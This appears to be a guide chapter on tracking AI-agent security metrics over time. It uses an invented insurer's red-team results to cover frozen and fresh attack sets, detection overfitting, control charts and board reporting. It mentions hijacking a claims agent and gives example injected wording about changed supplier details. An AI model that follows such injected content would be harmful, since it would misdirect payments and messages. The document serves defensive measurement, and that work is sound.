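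Herley argues that lists of security measures therefore only grow. People can add a measure because of a new or even imagined attack, but no evidence can justify removing it. They also can't rank measures by importance if each is supposedly essential. A gap register can have the same problem, because people can list any missing control as a weakness, and no period without incidents, however long, can prove that the control was unnecessary.

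One reply is that Herley asks too much of a single observation. In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym answer several common complaints that security research isn't scientific. They argue that these complaints often rely on an older philosophy of science, and that researchers in other fields also judge explanations by many kinds of evidence instead of waiting for one decisive refutation. On this view, tests, incidents and knowledge of how an attack works can together make it reasonable to drop a defense, even though none of them proves the system is safe without it.

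The reply correctly describes how people can make reasonable decisions, but it doesn't justify the absolute claim that a system is insecure without some control. A program can avoid this problem by stating how much a control should achieve. For example, it can replace "The assistant needs an approval step," which is impossible to refute, with "The approval step cuts the success rate of these attacks from 5 percent to below 1 percent," which could turn out to be false.

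The team can test the second claim by running the same attacks against the copy of the assistant with the approval step on and off. If the step makes no difference, even against skilled testers who adapt their attacks, the team has a good reason to spend the money elsewhere. The team still won't know that the assistant is secure, and the approval step might have stopped an attack that nobody tried.

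## Measuring the same things repeatedly over time

Testing the email assistant with the approval step on and off shows what that step achieves on the day of the test. To tell whether the whole program is improving, the team has to repeat its measurements every quarter and keep everything except the defenses as constant as it can. Otherwise a better number may come from a new definition, an easier set of attacks or a more lenient judge.

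The example in this section is Tarnwick, an invented insurance company. Its AI agents read claims and answer customers' mail, and its security team has measured the agents' defenses for four quarters.

### Definitions, judges and tools

For each measure, the team writes one page that gives the formula, the list of techniques and its version, the standard of proof, the events that start and stop each clock, and the location of the raw records. The team can check the page by giving it to an outsider along with last quarter's records. If the outsider calculates a different number from the team's, the definition is incomplete.

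The test budget (attacks, runs per attack and compute), the judge and the testers' tools should also stay the same, and the team should record any exception. If a vendor withdraws the model that acts as judge, the team can rescore saved results from one quarter with the new judge. If the old judge counted 8 percent of those attacks as successful and the new one counts 11 percent, the change of judge accounts for the 3-point difference. When attack tools change, half the testers can keep the old tools for one quarter for comparison.

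Every percentage needs an uncertainty interval and the count it is based on, because a detection rate of 90 percent is much less certain if it comes from 10 attacks than if it comes from 1,000.

The data also have to come from the same source throughout. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that the average time to remediate vulnerabilities in one set of data fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 days in 2025. But *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), cites a Verizon report in which the mean rose from 32 to 43 days. Combining the first source's earlier figure with the second's later one would show an improvement from 63 to 43 days, while the reverse would show remediation slowing from 32 to 38 days. Surveys can suggest something different again, as in Sutherland (2026), *74% of Organizations Remediate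 Vulnerabilities Within a Week*. Tarnwick can use such figures as background, but it should judge its trend only from its own records.

### When the catalog grows

ATLAS now has monthly releases, so Tarnwick's list of techniques will keep changing. In the third quarter, the team added 20 new techniques to its original 80. It then rebased the figures for the first two quarters (recalculated them on the longer list) by testing the new techniques against saved copies of the earlier systems.

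| Quarter | Detected, of the original 80 | Detected, of the new 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 (45%) | 38 (38%), recalculated |
| 2 | 44 (55%) | 47 (47%), recalculated |
| 3 | 52 (65%) | 56 (56%) |
| 4 | 56 (70%) | 63 (63%) |

Coverage rose by 25 percentage points on both lists. If Tarnwick had switched lists in the third quarter, it would have reported 45, 55, 56 and 63 percent. The team would have seemed to make almost no progress that quarter, even though coverage rose by 10 points on the old list and 9 on the new one.

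Tarnwick should report both columns for about a year and then drop the old one. If it has no saved copy of the earlier system, it can sometimes work out from old logs and rules whether a detection would have fired. It should label these recalculated figures because they are weaker evidence than a test. If it can't recalculate them, the chart should have a visible break between the two lists.

### Marking changes of model and guardrail

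A chart of results should show the date of every change to the model, the guardrails, the standing instructions and the agents' tools. Without those dates, a team may credit its own work for an improvement that came from the vendor.

In August, Tarnwick's vendor replaced the model behind the claims agent. The security team ran the same 200 attacks the day before and the day after, and the detection rate fell from 78 to 74 percent. The new model worded its tool calls differently, and some of the rules relied on the old wording. The team repaired those rules and added others, so the rate for the whole quarter was 83 percent, up from 72 percent in the second quarter. Nobody would have noticed from the quarterly figures alone that the new model had made detection worse.

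### Microsoft's published series

Few companies repeatedly publish the same security metrics. Microsoft does for its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program it announced in November 2023. The program covers general security as well as AI, so readers can learn little from its results about attacks on AI systems in particular, but the results show how hard it is to keep metrics consistent over time.

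The most consistent series covers identity tokens, the digital passes that identify a user to a program. It tracks the share of these tokens that Microsoft's apps validate with a standard software library. That share was 73 percent in Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), 90 percent in its *Securing our future* (2025), which announced the April 2025 report, and 94 percent in its online summary of the November 2025 results. The descriptions of the measure are close enough to treat the rise as real.

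The series in the next table are harder to interpret. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (MFA) is a login check that a fake website can't capture and reuse. The November figures come from the online summary and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a post with the same title as the April one. The July figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026).

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
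|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant MFA | 92% of employee productivity accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user/device pairs |
| Credentials isolated between environments | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Detections | More than 200 added | More than 250 in total | More than 350 in total |
| Cloud vulnerabilities mitigated within the target time | 73% | 72% | No rate in the announcement |

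The MFA percentages don't all have the same denominator. An account isn't the same as a device, so part of the rise from 92 to 99.6 percent may come from the new definition. The last two percentages may share a denominator, in which case the unprotected share fell from 0.4 to 0.03 percent, a 13-fold reduction that is easy to miss when both percentages are so close to 100.

Microsoft says it expanded the program's scope before both figures, so the seemingly flat mitigation rate could reflect either better or worse performance on the original scope. Suppose the original scope had 1,000 vulnerabilities and the expansion added 500. If Microsoft met its target for 80 percent of the original group, up from 73 percent, and 56 percent of the added group, the overall rate would be 72 percent. The overall rate would be the same if performance on the original group fell to 70 percent and the rate for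 the added group was 76 percent. Reporting the old and new scopes separately would show which happened.

Microsoft also describes the 73 percent in two ways. In the April announcement, it is the rate of success in addressing vulnerabilities within a reduced time. In *Accelerate vulnerability mitigation (Secure Future Initiative)*, it is the share of vulnerabilities for which the program reduced the time to mitigate. These are different achievements, because a company can meet a 30-day deadline for 73 percent of its vulnerabilities without fixing any of them faster than before.

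The figures for network isolation are even less clear. In November, Microsoft had about 1.1 million resources in "learning mode" and around 500,000 in "enforced mode." In July it reported isolation across 1 million resources. If all of these were in enforced mode, the number in that mode had roughly doubled, but if the figure includes learning mode, the combined total may have fallen.

Microsoft also grades its own progress on the program's objectives, which numbered 28 in 2025. In April 2025, it rated 5 as nearing completion and 11 as showing significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) puts those counts at 5 and 12. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) adds a category for objectives at their target state and lists 3 there, 3 nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. Microsoft warns that its objectives "might shift over time," and it wrote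 in 2024 that it may never reach 100 percent on many standards because the amount of work keeps changing. Readers therefore need to know which objectives changed as well as how many moved up a grade.

Repeated grades are more believable if items marked complete can later be downgraded. CSC 2.0 (2025), a project that tracks US cybersecurity policy, reports that the fully implemented share of 82 recommendations fell from 48 to 35 percent in a year. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations had lost that status.

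The Microsoft series is good evidence that the company has extended its security controls to more accounts and systems. It's much weaker evidence that Microsoft has become harder to attack, because the number of detections doesn't show how many attacks those detections catch. In 2024 Microsoft wrote that it validates its detections with continuous simulated attacks, so it may already have the data to calculate a detection rate. Paul Robichaux, who reviewed the April 2025 results for Practical 365, thought it was hard to tell from outside whether the initiative was working.

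### Frozen and fresh attacks

Tarnwick measures its detection rate with two sets of attacks covering its 12 most critical techniques. The frozen set has 200 attacks that stay the same every quarter, and the fresh set has 50 new attacks that the red team writes each quarter. The team runs each attack 10 times and measures the share of runs that raise a usable alert.

| Quarter | Frozen set, 200 attacks | Fresh set, 50 attacks |
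|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% (1,200 of 2,000 runs) | 58% (290 of 500 runs) |
| 2 | 72% (1,440) | 57% (285) |
| 3 | 83% (1,660) | 60% (300) |
| 4 | 91% (1,820) | 59% (295) |

Each fresh result has a margin of about 14 points either way, based on the 50 attacks rather than the 500 runs.

In the first quarter the detection rates for frozen and new attacks were almost the same, so the frozen set was a fair sample of what the red team could write. By the fourth quarter the rates were 32 points apart, more than twice the difference's margin of error of about 14 points. The program has overfitted to the frozen set. It now detects most of those attacks but seems no better at detecting new ones.

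This can happen without cheating. After each test, the engineers write rules to detect the frozen attacks they missed. Suppose six of those attacks contain the phrase "corrected supplier details." A rule that looks for this phrase detects all six, but an attacker who writes "updated bank information" avoids it. The engineers have fixed real weaknesses, since someone might reuse one of those attacks, but they have done little to stop attackers who use different wording.

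The frozen set is still useful for detecting declines. Because its attacks never change, it showed that the new model in August had lowered the score by 4 points. It can't show how well the program would handle attacks that the engineers haven't seen.

A real gain would have raised both rates. If the fresh results had been 58, 66, 75 and 83 percent, the 25-point gain between the first and last quarters would have exceeded its margin of error of about 17 points. The actual change was 1 point, with a margin of about 19, so a real gain of up to 20 points is still possible. With 50 attacks a quarter, Tarnwick has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25-point gain between two quarters. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point gain, it would need about 360 attacks a quarter.

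### Matching the difficulty of fresh attacks

The results on fresh attacks may also have stayed flat because the red team got better at writing them. Each set would then have been harder than the last, and the defenses would have improved just enough to keep up. Conversely, if tired testers write easier attacks each quarter, the detection rate rises even though the defenses stay the same.

Tarnwick can reduce this problem by giving the red team the same instructions every quarter, including how many attacks to write for each technique and route, how many hours to spend on each attack and which tools to use. It could also have the red team write 200 attacks at the start of the year, hide them from the engineers and draw 50 at random each quarter. The four sets would differ in difficulty only by chance, but the fourth set would contain no attack methods developed in the previous nine months.

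The best check is to run the latest fresh set against a saved copy of the first quarter's system. If the old system had detected only 40 percent of the fourth set and the current one 59 percent, the defenses would have improved by 19 points, which would not have shown in the flat series. At Tarnwick the old system detected 57 percent. Only 5 of the 50 attacks had different results on the two systems, with the current system doing better on 3 and worse on 2. The gain was therefore 2 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This estimate is much more precise than the comparison between quarters because both systems faced the same attacks. The fourth set was about as hard as the first, and the defenses had improved little or not at all against new attacks.

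The engineers should see the fresh attacks only after the quarter's test ends. They can then use those attacks to write better rules, and the red team writes new attacks for the next quarter.

### Control charts

Even a consistent series goes up and down by chance. A control chart plots one measure over time with an upper and a lower limit calculated from its past variation. A result outside the limits probably has a specific cause, so only those results are worth investigating. Walter Shewhart developed the method in the 1920s for factory production.

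Tarnwick charts the median time that analysts take to open an alert, because it has hundreds of alerts a month. The first eight monthly figures were 50, 46, 55, 49, 44, 52, 47 and 57 minutes, with an average of 50. The differences from one month to the next were 4, 9, 6, 5, 8, 5 and 10 minutes, an average of 6.7. The limits are

average ± 2.66 × average difference = 50 ± 2.66 × 6.7 = 50 ± 18,

so the chart runs from 32 to 68 minutes. The factor 2.66 turns the average difference into about three standard deviations, if the months are independent and their variation roughly follows a bell curve.

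A figure of 41 minutes in the ninth month would be the best so far but well inside the limits, so it would be weak evidence that the new shift schedule helped. A figure of 30 would be outside the limits and worth investigating. A smaller change can show up as a long run of results on one side of the average. If nothing has changed, the chance that any particular eight months all fall on the same side is about 1 in 128.

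Eight months is a short baseline, so the team should recalculate the limits as it collects more data. It should also start new limits after a change that clearly moved the results. Recalculating every month without such a reason would let a slow decline widen the limits and go unnoticed.

For a percentage from a test of known size, the team can calculate the expected variation without a long history. The average of the four fresh results is 58.5 percent. With 50 attacks, the limits are

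58.5% ± 3 × √(0.585 × 0.415 ÷ 50) = 58.5% ± 21 points,

or about 38 to 79 percent. All four results are close to the middle. A single quarter would need a detection rate of at least 80 percent to count as a signal, so a chart with such wide limits is useful mainly to stop the team from celebrating a rise of 3 points.

Counts of rare events often can't be charted usefully. If incidents occur independently at an average of a per quarter, the lower control limit is a − 3√a. With an average of 4, that is −2, so even a quarter without incidents can't fall below it. The limit is above zero only when the average exceeds 9. A program with fewer incidents can combine quarters into years or plot the number of days between incidents. At 4 incidents a quarter, the average gap is 23 days, and a gap of 150 days or more would occur by chance only about once in 700 gaps. A long gap may still mean that the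 team stopped noticing incidents. With only a few incidents, it is better to list the individual detection times than to report their mean, because changes in durations are visible only in large samples.

### Reading measures together

Several combinations of results look contradictory or have more than one explanation. For each combination, the last column of the table gives a check that helps to choose between the explanations.

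| What the measures show | Favorable explanation | Unfavorable explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rises but the detection rate on fresh attacks stays flat | The new detections work, but the fresh set has few attacks on those techniques | The new detections recognize only one way of carrying out each technique | Run several variants of each newly covered technique |
| Time to detect rises while more old incidents surface | Better searches find attacks that used to stay hidden | Analysts have also become slower at recognizing new attacks | Group incidents by the quarter they began, and compare timed exercises |
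| The gap register grows while its oldest severe gaps decline | The team looks harder and fixes the worst gaps first | New systems add gaps faster than the team closes them, or someone lowered the severity of old gaps | Date each gap by the launch of its system, and check why each severe gap left the list |
| Incidents fall while monitoring also falls | Fewer attacks succeed | The team sees fewer of the attacks that succeed | Compare only the systems monitored in both periods, and run exercises on the others |

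Tarnwick fits the first combination. Its coverage rose from 45 to 70 percent of the original list, but it counted a technique as covered after one usable alert in one test. When the red team tried four other ways of carrying out each of the 20 newly covered techniques, only 23 of the 80 attempts raised a usable alert. The new detections help a little, but they are much narrower than the coverage figure suggests.

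Tarnwick's mean time to detect rose from 3 days in the first quarter to 42 in the fourth because a search of older logs found two attacks that were 90 and 150 days old. The four attacks that began in the fourth quarter still took an average of 3 days to detect, so there is no sign that analysts became slower.

Tarnwick's gap register grew from 100 to 140 entries, while the number of severe gaps open for more than 90 days fell from 11 to 4. Six of the original 11 had a verified fix, one had become an accepted risk and the other four were still open. The register grew partly because Tarnwick had more to defend. Agents it had launched during the year accounted for 25 of the 40 additional gaps.

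The last row needs to be adjusted for exposure, which here is the number of agents monitored. Suppose a company has 100 agents in both periods, monitors 80 of them at first and 40 later, and sees its incidents fall from 10 to 6. Its incidents per 100 monitored agents have risen from 12.5 to 15. This rise isn't conclusive, because the company may have stopped monitoring its safest agents. It should also compare the two periods using only the 40 agents it monitored throughout.

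An example from general IT shows why time to remediate needs to be read together with the number of vulnerabilities to be fixed. In the Verizon figures that CIS quotes, the mean time to fix vulnerabilities rose by a third while the median organization faced roughly 50 percent more critical ones. CIS describes remediation productivity as stagnant, but teams could have fixed more vulnerabilities than before and still fallen behind. Abbasi supports the second explanation in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), writing that defenders are working harder than ever and still losing ground. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied more than a billion remediation records for the analysis, but it also sells software for managing vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities fixed per organization each year would show whether teams had slowed down or had received more work.

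### A one-page report for the board

A board needs the main finding first, then the figures behind it, the changes that affect comparisons, and then the decision it has to make. Tarnwick's fourth-quarter report could read as follows.

Tarnwick's AI systems are better protected against attacks the security team already knew about, but the team has no good evidence that the systems are harder to attack with new methods. The company also has more to defend, because its number of AI agents more than doubled during the year.

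| Measure | First quarter | Fourth quarter | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, new attacks | 58% (290 of 500 runs) | 59% (295 of 500 runs) | No measurable gain; each figure could be off by 14 points |
| Detection rate, known attacks | 60% (1,200 of 2,000 runs) | 91% (1,820 of 2,000 runs) | The team fixed many known weaknesses |
| False alarms on ordinary messages | 20 of 2,000 | 22 of 2,000 | No measurable change |
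| Expert time to hijack the claims agent | Median 6 hours, fastest 2 (5 testers) | Median 7 hours, fastest 2 (5 testers) | No measurable gain |
| Coverage, original list | 36 of 80 (45%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | One tested alert per technique, often easy to avoid |
| Coverage, current list | 38 of 100 (38%) | 63 of 100 (63%) | The same trend on the longer list |
| Critical techniques detected in several variants | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | No change |
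| Timed exercises | 8 of 12 recognized, median 9 hours | 9 of 12 recognized, median 7 hours | Too few to show a change |
| Mean time to detect real attacks | 3 days (4 attacks) | 42 days (6 attacks) | Two old attacks surfaced; the four new ones took 3 days on average |
| Time until half of severe gaps had a verified fix | 62 days (20 gaps) | 45 days (22 gaps) | Promising, but too few to be sure |
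| Open gaps | 100, including 11 severe ones over 90 days old | 140, including 4 severe ones over 90 days old | Faster work on the worst gaps, but more gaps overall |
| AI agents whose actions the team logs | 12 of 20 | 36 of 45 | Better monitoring of a larger number of agents |

**Changes that affect comparisons.** In the third quarter, the team added 20 techniques to its list and recalculated the earlier figures. The vendor replaced the claims agent's model in August, which lowered detection of known attacks by 4 points until the team repaired its rules. The judge, the number of test runs and the testers' tools stayed the same all year.

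Nine agents still have no logging, so the team could miss attacks on them. The tests of new attacks are also too small to reveal an improvement of less than about 20 points from one quarter to the next.

The team asks the board for money to add an approval step before any agent sends a payment or message to a new recipient, and to log the remaining nine agents. It expects the approval step to raise the median time an expert needs to hijack the claims agent from 7 hours to more than 20. Five testers will repeat the timed attack with the same tools next quarter, and the team will report the result even if it falls short of 20 hours.
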